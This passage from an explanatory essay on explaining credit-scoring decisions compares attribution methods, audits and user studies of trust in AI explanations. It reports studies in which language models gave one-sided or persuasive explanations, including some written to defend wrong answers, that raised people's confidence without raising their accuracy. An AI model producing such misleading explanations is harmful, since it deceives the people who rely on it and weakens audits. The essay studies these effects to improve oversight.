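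Newer models also give true but one-sided reasons. Arunkumar V (2026, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*) collected 141,750 explanations that 20 language models gave for why requests were refused under rules on matters such as food assistance, student aid and computer access. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets, so if the family had reduced them and reapplied, it would have been refused again.

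Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for a refusal, 37 per cent cited nothing the person could change to get approved. In the part of the test where refusals had several reasons, the strongest models cited enough for approval in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. When Arunkumar V asked AI judges whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge could identify the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the person approved. The lender's checker should ask this too, whoever wrote the explanation.

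### Applicants who might game the score

A lender may say that it withholds reasons because applicants would exploit them. Researchers call it strategic classification when people change their details in response to the rule used to judge them. Some applicants deceive the lender, for example by inventing a pay rise. Others make real improvements, such as paying bills on time or taking a better-paid job, which isn't cheating even if they do it to qualify.

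The risk therefore depends on which details people can fake. The lender can check income against payslips, length of employment with the employer, and missed payments with the bank. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), which studies strategically withholding advice on how to get approved, cites an earlier finding that transparent explanations are less risky when there are effective ways to detect faking. Secrecy is easier to justify for a fraud detector that flags payments above a certain amount, because a thief who knows the limit can make smaller payments.

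The lender can't both give exact reasons and keep this formula secret. If a letter lists the points for each input, the applicant can work out all three weights by division. The lender could instead recommend an action, such as "An income of €4,400 would have been enough." *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) proves that such recommendations, which include counterfactuals, are sufficient to prompt any response that doesn't harm the applicant. But the lender still chooses which recommendation to give, and could instead write "Seven more years in your job would have been enough," which is also true but much less useful to the applicant.

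Another option is to be vague on purpose. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider disclosing only a range of possible rules. They compare this to preparing for an interview on uncertain topics, which gives an advantage to candidates who already know them all. The lender could announce that a missed payment lowers a score by 6 to 10 points. A cautious applicant would try to make up 10 points when 8 would be enough. Hikri and Rosenfeld choose the range that makes the system most accurate, which is the lender's goal but may not be the applicant's.

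### Comparing safeguards

The lender could hide the effect of time in the job by comparing young applicants with people who earn more. Four safeguards would affect this tactic differently.

| Safeguard | What it would do here |
|---|---|
| Explanation method fixed in advance | Stop the lender choosing a new comparison for each applicant, but not stop it adopting a misleading one for everybody |
| Independent access to the model | Let an auditor change only the years in the job and watch the score |
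| Logs of decisions and explanations | Reveal a comparison that changes from case to case |
| Mandatory argument against the output | Put time in the job into the letter, if whoever writes the argument knows about it |

A lender can prove that it followed a fixed method without revealing its model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the model's weights. With every decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without disclosing the weights, that it computed the explanation correctly from them. The explanation method is a version of LIME, which relies on random samples, so the customer contributes a random number to stop the lender from choosing convenient samples. In tests on neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it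 took 0.12 seconds.

This prevents the lender from using one model to decide and another to explain. But the proof would also pass if the lender had committed to a discriminatory model or an unhelpful explanation method, so somebody other than the lender should help choose the method. One example in the American rules compares a refused applicant with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the threshold because it shows the applicant where she fell short of approval. Wells Fargo's researchers allowed for such a comparison but illustrated their procedure with a much stronger profile.

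As an alternative, applicants could pool their letters in a log and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can take an enormous number of cases. Many methods explain a decision with a simple rule that holds only for similar people, so an auditor needs several similar people to check it. If only one applicant in a million is similar enough, a log of 100,000 decisions will usually contain nobody to compare. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, and a formula with only three inputs is far easier to check. Applicants can also use logs to check whether the lender kept its word. An applicant refused at €4,400 needs a dated copy of the letter in which the lender told her €4,400 would be enough, and a record of which formula was in use.

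For complex models, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an independent auditor needs access to more than a collection of decisions and explanations. Bordt and colleagues also prefer direct tests, but warn that examining a large system takes staff and money, and that even the full code can't show which explanation is "correct". Lenders may also resist access by claiming trade secrecy. Even if an auditor gets access, the applicant still needs the letter to decide what to do about her refusal.

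A mandatory argument against the output would reach the loan applicant directly. The lender might have to add, "The missed payment is unconfirmed, and our formula gives fewer points to people who have recently started work." Researchers have tested arguments for and against AI answers on readers, but a lender that writes both sides can make the opposing argument weak. An advice centre or an auditor with access to the model should write the opposing argument. They have interests too, so the lender should be able to correct factual errors in the argument but not remove it.

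## Choosing between explanations that give different reasons

A lender may choose a comparison to serve its own interests, but even a lender without that motive has to choose one, because the formula doesn't determine which "main reason" belongs in the applicant's letter.

### Three answers about one refusal

Suppose the invented lender's average applicant earns €3,200 a month, has been in the job for seven years and has missed 1.5 payments, for a score of 34. The average approved applicant earns €4,500, has been in the job for eight years and has missed 0.25 payments, for a score of 59. The table breaks down the gap between each of these scores and the refused applicant's score of 26.

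| Compared with | Income | Time in the job | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | −2 | −10 | +4 | −8 |
| Average approved applicant | −15 | −12 | −6 | −33 |

When a rejected loan applicant is compared with the average applicant, the main reason for her low score is her short time in the job, and her one missed payment counts in her favour because the average applicant has missed more. When she is compared with the average approved applicant, the main reason is her income, and the same missed payment counts against her. A counterfactual explanation instead gives changes that would have got her the loan, which are either €1,400 more a month or seven more years in the job.

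All three explanations are correct because they answer different questions. The top row explains why she scored lower than applicants in general, and the bottom row shows how she differs from the people who get loans. The counterfactual explains what would have changed the decision.

Many attribution methods, including SHAP, use Shapley values. These divide the difference between the model's outputs for a case and a comparison among the inputs, by switching the inputs from one to the other in every possible order and averaging each input's effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the result as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output, and points out that perhaps nobody expected the average. The lender's average applicant would score 34 and also be refused, so comparing a refused applicant with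 her can't explain the refusal.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If half of all applicants had missed no payments and half had missed three, the refused applicant's one missed payment would lower her score by 8 points compared with the first half and raise it by 16 compared with the second. The average would be the +4 in the table, which describes neither comparison. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found this in a model that predicts bicycle hire. The hour of the day had a tiny effect on average but the largest effect in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

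Merrick and Taly also examined a model, trained on data from the lender Lending Club, that had turned down a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower's application with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed to have no effect. When they compared it with accepted applications, all three counted against the borrower, although the number of recently opened accounts still counted most. A neutral comparison would avoid the need to choose between these groups, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that there may not be one.

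### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They objected when methods picked out different inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite effects. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the numbers didn't bother them, since the methods use different scales.

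The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Four consider only the most important inputs, whether their effect is positive or negative; here we use the top two. The table shows all six measures for the lender's two comparisons.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs that both explanations share | 1 of 2 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top inputs in the same position | 0 of 2 |
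| Sign agreement | Shared top inputs with the same direction | 1 of 2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top inputs with the same position and direction | 0 of 2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |

Krishna and colleagues then tested six methods on eight models, using four datasets that covered criminal defendants, German borrowers, news articles and photographs. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. The other four used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

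For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had one of 0.001.

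In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and in another third they said that an explanation matched their intuition. Some simply said that LIME and SHAP were better for data in tables.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The often-quoted finding that 86 per cent of practitioners had no principled method is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the profession, but the 12 clearly had no common rule to follow.

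Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky. One participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of bias. Someone who preferred whichever explanation looked more sensible could have discarded that one and missed the problem it might have revealed.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Attribution methods measure different properties of a model, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices behind the differences:

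- what it means for an input to be absent
- what to compare the case with
- the path by which the inputs change from the comparison to the case
- which altered cases count as nearby
- how to pass a score back through the layers of a neural network

Every method involves at least one of these choices, so Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two explanations is correct.

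An invented example from Merrick and Taly shows why the meaning of "absent" matters. A removals firm uses a model that recommends hiring every man and no woman, whether or not they can lift. In the firm's data, every good lifter is a man. One version of SHAP fills in a missing fact from people who share the known facts, so when the only known fact is that an applicant is a good lifter, it fills in "man". It therefore gives sex and lifting equal credit for the recommendation, 0.05 each. KernelSHAP ignores the link between the two facts and gives all 0.10 to sex. An auditor looking for discrimination needs KernelSHAP's result, because the other version makes a model that uses only sex look half as biased as it is.

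The choice of units can also change how an explanation ranks the reasons. In the lender's formula, the gradient is 10 for income in thousands of euros, 2 for years in the job and −8 for missed payments. If the lender recorded income in single euros, the gradient for income would be 0.01, and income would fall from first place to last, although the decisions would stay the same. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's figure gives 30, 4 and −8 with either unit. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues on data in tables, plain gradients consistently disagreed with gradients multiplied by the input.

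In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between explanations to inputs that change each other's effects and to inputs that are statistically related, like sex and lifting in the removals firm. They divide the data into groups in which both influences are small. Suppose a larger loan raises the risk score of self-employed people and lowers that of employees by the same amount. A method that averages over everyone may report no effect, while another reports the full effect. If the data are divided into self-employed people and employees, both methods give the same answer within each group.

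This would not solve the lender's problem, because the main reason still changes with the comparison even though the three inputs are just added together. Dividing people into groups also changes the comparison, so the explanation should name the group.

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models, as Bordt and colleagues found with diabetes data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how often this happens across 20 datasets, using pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8 per cent of these pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important inputs. In census data, a person's sex could be among the top three for one model but not for another, so an audit would flag only one of them. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model, so the lender must explain the model that made the decision,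 not a simpler one that usually agrees with it.

### Training models so that explanations agree

Developers can also change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods:

total penalty = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The developer chooses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. At 0, the model is trained only to predict well, and higher values put more weight on agreement between explanations. The researchers penalised disagreement between two gradient methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a comparison input to the input being explained.

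With λ at 0.5, these two methods ranked 96 per cent of pairs of inputs in the same order on Californian housing data, up from 87 per cent. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56 to 79 per cent for LIME and SmoothGrad, another gradient method. On electricity data, the change reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) had already reported that other changes to training increased agreement for language models, generally with little loss of performance.

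Explanation methods could agree because they had all become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random inputs that were useless for prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five inputs in 11.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after training for agreement. The explanations had therefore not become obviously worse, but this test can't show that they ranked the useful inputs correctly.

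Two methods can both be wrong even when they agree, and *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) argues that they can both be right when they disagree. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words in a sentence contradict each other, for example, there may be no fact about which matters more. Neely and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.27 between five attribution methods on language tasks, but concluded that this didn't show which methods were bad. They recommend testing each method directly.

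Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement does not in itself make a model easier to interpret, but they see it as a check that makes the choice of method matter less. Training for agreement is useful to a developer who hasn't yet chosen a model, but it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made. It also wouldn't help with the lender's formula, which is already as simple as such training could make it and still gives different main reasons for different comparisons.

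### Tests of faithfulness can disagree too

A direct test changes some inputs and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight such tests and found that they check different claims. Some change the inputs an explanation names to see whether the output changes, while others keep those inputs and change the rest to see whether the output stays the same.

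The sentence "We refused you because of your low income" can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If the applicant had the average approved applicant's income of €4,500, she would score 41 and get the loan, so the refusal did depend on her income. But if she kept her own income and had the approved averages for the other two inputs, she would score 30 + 16 − 2 = 44 and also get the loan, so her income alone was not enough for a refusal.

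Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. A single good result doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful in general. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluated explanations of models that read documents, five measures of faithfulness ranked the explanation methods similarly, but two others were unrelated to the rest.

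Good scores also don't guarantee that an explanation helps anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in absent inputs. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as loans and financial transactions. No version measurably improved their accuracy over seeing no explanation, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Three versions raised the odds that reviewers were more confident by roughly 50 to 60 per cent. The standard technical measures did not predict which explanations people found clear.

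### A procedure for choosing

The lender can first state the reader's question and fix the comparison, then choose a method that answers the question, test the result for faithfulness, and disclose any remaining disagreement.

Choosing between explanations should start with the reader's question, because the question often decides the next two steps. Merrick and Taly give the example of a student who wants to know why an essay got a B+. The student needs a comparison with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. Likewise, an applicant who asks why she was refused needs a comparison with people who only just qualified.

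The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official guidance on credit refusal notices, allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with either all applicants or people at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose people who only just qualify for the invented lender's loans average €3,900 a month, five years in the job and one missed payment, for a score of 41. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 9 points for income, 6 for time in the job and none for the missed payment. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, whereas time in the job was the main reason in the comparison with all applicants. The lender should choose one comparison in advance for each question.

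| Reader's question | Comparison | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant: why did I miss out? | People who only just qualified | Feature attribution | Income −9, time in the job −6 |
| Applicant: what would have got me the loan? | Herself, with one change | Counterfactual | €1,400 more a month, or seven more years in the job |
| Applicant: does the bank's mistake matter? | Herself, without the missed payment | Run the formula again | She would score 34 and still be refused |
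| Auditor: does the formula favour people who stay in one job? | The same people, with different years in the job | Change only that input | Each year adds 2 points |

Some methods combine these approaches. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a version of SHAP that uses counterfactual cases as its point of comparison. This version is better than ordinary SHAP at identifying the inputs that would change a decision. It could suit a lender that uses a complex model and has applicants who want to know what to change.

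The test of an explanation should match the claim it makes. The applicant would score 35 if she had the income of people who only just qualified, 32 if she had their time in the job, and 41 if she had both. The letter must therefore name both inputs, because naming only one would suggest that changing it was enough.

With a complex model, the lender should also rule out chance as the cause of a disagreement, since many methods rely on random samples. If the disagreement disappears with more samples, the letter doesn't need to include it. When Merrick and Taly used 100 comparisons for the bicycle model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the hour ran from −36 to 15. With all their test data, it ran from 0 to 5.1.

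Other differences do, but briefly. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. The lender could write:

> You scored 26 and needed 40. Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost 9 points for income and 6 for time in your job. Compared with all applicants, your time in your job affected your score more than your income did. If nothing else had changed, an income of €4,400 or seven more years in your job would have been enough. You lost 8 points because your bank recorded a missed payment. We suggest checking that record, although we would have refused the loan even without it.

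The auditor should get the full figures for both comparisons, along with the method's name and settings. Two methods may still give different answers to the same question with the same comparison, even when both pass the test that fits the claim. In that case, the lender should name the inputs on which the methods agree and say that it can't rank the others.

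## Testing whether each group has understood

A lender can choose its reasons carefully and still send a letter that people misunderstand, so it has to test each version on the people who will read it. Before testing, it has to decide what counts as understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey that found user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged, so readers need to know what the researchers measured to interpret a favourable result.

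### Four measures of understanding

The table shows how the invented lender could measure an applicant's understanding in four ways.

| Measure | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand our decision, from 1 to 5? | None |
| Comprehension | How many points did the missed payment cost you? | 8 |
| Prediction | Would we lend to someone on €3,500 a month with four years in the job and no missed payments? | Yes, with 43 points |
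| Telling right from wrong | Someone on €3,600 with three years in the job and one missed payment got a letter saying that he scored 50 and will get the loan. Is it correct? | No. The letter added 8 points for the missed payment. He should have scored 34. |

Asking readers whether they feel they understand is the easiest test and the least informative. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people believed they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues later found that people who had read explanations of an AI model felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

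Comprehension questions have correct answers, but an applicant may be able to copy the 8 from her letter without knowing what it means for her. Prediction is harder because she must apply what she learned to a new case.

An explanation can help people use an output without helping them predict the next one. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw no explanation, a feature attribution, a single counterfactual or a range of counterfactuals (for the lender, "€4,400 or more"). When participants could see the model's prediction, those shown ranges estimated the true price better than those shown no explanation. They were also more willing to let the model decide. But when participants had to guess what the model would predict for other houses, none of the explanations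 made a significant difference. The paper calls ranges clearly superior, but their advantage was significant only over no explanation, not over the other two kinds.

Telling right outputs from wrong ones matters most when readers rely on the output. Tests of comprehension and prediction usually show people correct outputs, so they don't measure whether people notice errors. A loan officer could answer every question about a correct score and still approve a loan because of a wrong one. She also has to accept correct scores for the lender to benefit from the system. Prediction may be the better test for someone who only wants to learn how credit scoring works.

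This measure works only if the tester knows which outputs are right. The lender can test whether people notice a wrong sum or a false reason, but not whether they notice that a refused applicant would have repaid.

The lender should report results for each group separately, whatever measure it uses. Suppose 90 loan officers each accept 10 per cent of wrong letters and 10 applicants each accept 50 per cent. The average is 14 per cent, which doesn't show that applicants accept half of the wrong letters. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recorded familiarity with AI and with credit applications separately. Of its 316 participants, 60 knew little or nothing about AI and 91 about credit applications.

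Groups can also differ in ways nobody expected. In the house-price study, men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, and no other characteristic Röber and colleagues recorded explained this. Nimmo and colleagues found no such difference in their comprehension test, so it would be premature to write separate letters for men and women.

### Precision, recall and false trust

Suppose an applicant reads 20 replies from the lender's chatbot, of which 10 are right and 10 are wrong. She accepts 8 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Researchers can describe her judgement with several percentages:

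- Recall is the share of right answers that she accepts: 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.
- Precision is the share of the answers she accepts that are right: 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent.
- False trust is the remainder of the answers she accepts: 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent.
- Wrong-answer acceptance is the share of wrong answers that she accepts: 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent.

False trust depends on how accurate the chatbot is as well as on the reader. If 190 out of 200 replies were right and she judged them as before, she would accept 152 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Her false trust would fall below 3 per cent, although she would be no better at spotting errors. Her wrong-answer acceptance would still be 40 per cent, so that measure is more useful for comparing explanations.

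### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge answers they can't easily check. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answers were right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Half the problems were the same for everyone, and the other half varied at random. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

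The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had solved the problem.
- The answer with a short summary of the trace.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation. Another model wrote this after an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.
- The answer with arguments for and against it.

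The table shows the results in per cent. The last column shows how often people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 56.5 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
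| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 83.0 |
| For and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 72.4 |

The paper also reports precision and recall, and because half the answers were wrong, anyone can use these to work out wrong-answer acceptance:

wrong-answer acceptance = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the one-sided explanation, this gives 75.0 × 43.8 ÷ 56.2, or about 58 per cent. It gives about 53 per cent for the answer alone, 55 for the trace, 52 for the summary and 47 for arguments for and against. These figures differ slightly from the direct counts in the table, but the difference changes the result for traces, which are two points worse than the answer alone by the formula and marginally better by the direct count.

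In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones. If these texts had only been persuasive, acceptance should have risen about equally for both. The figures for traces therefore don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. False trust was also highest among people who saw no explanation, according to the paper's table, although Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it.

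Showing people arguments for and against an answer gave the most encouraging result, since they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. Some of the opposing arguments were weak. One argument against a correct answer was that the result would change if an integral were −1 instead of 1, a mistake the AI had not made. Such arguments do not seem to have made people suspicious of everything, since they would then have accepted fewer right answers too.

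The helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to which text to use. People most often called the one-sided explanation helpful, but they also accepted the largest number of wrong answers when they read it. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

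The best text also seemed to depend on the reader. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. Among those who said they might find it, 64 per cent of judgements were correct with arguments for and against, compared with 47 per cent with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the solution, 62 per cent were correct with the arguments and 80 per cent with the answer alone. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, in which extra material hinders people who don't need it. But few participants knew the solutions, and the 62 per cent could be as few as 8 correct judgements out of 13.

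### What 25 people per group can show

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rates at which they accepted those answers are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 63 per cent for traces and 37 to 57 per cent for arguments for and against. These intervals overlap so much that traces could be much worse than arguments for and against, or no worse.

The paper's main statistical analysis compares each of the other conditions with the one that gave arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017), and no other condition differed significantly on this measure. That result is fragile, because the interval for a simpler comparison in the same paper includes no difference. People judged answers more accurately with arguments for and against than with the answer alone (p = 0.032),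 but their accuracy was only 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

The researchers would have needed about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people judging four each, to have a four in five chance of detecting the 7-point difference in wrong-answer acceptance between those two conditions. The experiment justifies a larger test of arguments for and against, but it can't establish that traces mislead people or that they are safe.

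### Explanations that raised accuracy

Small groups can still reveal a large effect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 students saw only its answers. The other three groups of 20 also saw either its estimated probability for each option, an explanation by human experts, or its own explanation.

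| Condition | Students' accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students were 24 points more accurate with the AI's explanation than with its answer alone, and were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent. They also corrected more of its errors, so they weren't simply following it more often, but they still left more than half uncorrected.

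This seems to conflict with the results of Palod and colleagues, who found at most a modest benefit from explanations. The most likely reason is that the explanations differed in content. The one-sided explanations argued for a single answer, whereas Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every option in the LSAT questions, which gave students something to compare with its choice. In this respect, its explanations were more like arguments for and against.

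Another experiment in the same paper gives this reading some support. A hundred students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing picture in a pattern. This time the researchers asked a model to explain only the option it thought best. Students who saw these explanations agreed with 84 per cent of the model's correct answers but corrected only 16 per cent of its errors, the lowest rate of any group that had help from AI. But the differences between those groups were not statistically significant, and this experiment also used different models from the other one, and pictures instead of text.

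Commenting on every option may not be enough. The expert explanations came from a set that also covered every option, yet they improved accuracy much less. It may also matter whether people can check what they read. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a student can compare an explanation with the text. Someone who has never learned the relevant physics can't check an explanation of an exam problem, however many arguments she reads. The lender's letter is closer to the LSAT, since an applicant can check the sum and knows her own income.

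The participants and the scoring also differed. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students, who may be better at following an argument than the high-school graduates in the other experiment. Their students had to choose the right option, whereas the other participants only had to say whether an answer was correct. A student who rejected a wrong answer but chose another wrong one got no credit, so the two papers' error figures are not directly comparable.

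The effect on accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, but the test used ten questions and four AI errors, and other errors might have been easier or harder to spot. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, one of which is probably a copying mistake. Neither experiment shows that explanations help or mislead people in general, so the lender has to test its own explanations.

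### When confidence is all that rises

In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 students answered three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the answer, and was 49 per cent when they also saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

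The length of a text can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants could not see. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the model can.

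People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, such as a statement of uncertainty.

That remedy requires a model that expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw its probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only its answer. Before telling applicants to rely on its chatbot's expressions of doubt, the lender should therefore check whether the chatbot is wrong more often when it expresses doubt.

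A study that measures only how people feel can't detect this problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven AI systems, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. Both gains were larger for people who rarely used explanation tools. Results were similar for the 75 participants who passed every attention check.

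The researchers did not test whether anyone had understood the charts. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and observations of how people rely on the system. One text, which accompanied a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. This claim could increase readers' trust without helping them read the heatmap, and perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board.

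Truss and colleagues show that people like having text beside a chart, and a lender could reasonably use that finding to decide what to develop. But the larger gains among inexperienced people could mean either that they learned the most from the text or that they came away with the most unwarranted confidence.

### A test that nearly everyone passed

Testing comprehension doesn't help if the questions are too easy. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a website that explains a language model's inner workings with interactive charts and AI-written text. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. The researchers concluded that the website had reduced barriers to understanding for less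 experienced users.

With nine questions, a score of 0.95 means that novices got less than half a question wrong on average. Experts could not score above 1.00, so the test could not measure how much more they understood. Similarly, if a test asked applicants and loan officers only whether the lender had approved the loan, both groups could score perfectly even if only the loan officers understood the formula.

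The test also had no group that answered without the explanations, so the students might have done equally well from the charts alone. Many relied on the researcher in the room for context. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not significant, but with only 18 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant. Even the "novices" were studying computer science, so their scores are little evidence of how well the general public would understand the explanations.

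### A test plan

The lender can begin with five or six people from each group. Each person reads their group's version of the letter aloud and explains it in their own words while somebody notes what they misunderstand. This is too few people to give reliable percentages, but enough to find confusing sentences and questions that are too easy.

For the main test, the lender randomly gives half of each group the new version and half the current one. A separate set of applicants sees only "26, refuse". If they answer the test questions as well as those who read the letter, the questions don't measure what the letter adds, and the lender has to write harder ones.

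Each participant reads ten invented cases, five of which contain an error, without knowing how many there are. A card gives the person's true income, years in the job and missed payments, because a real applicant would know these. The errors should resemble ones the system has made or could make:

- a wrong total
- a missed payment that never happened
- "We refused your loan because of a missed payment", when the applicant would have been refused anyway
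- a promise that correcting the record will lead to approval
- a threshold of 30 instead of 40

For each case, participants say whether the letter is correct and how sure they are. They then answer a few comprehension and prediction questions, and finally rate the letter's clarity. They should have as much time as they would in practice. An applicant reading at home has far more than the 45 seconds that Kirchner and colleagues allowed.

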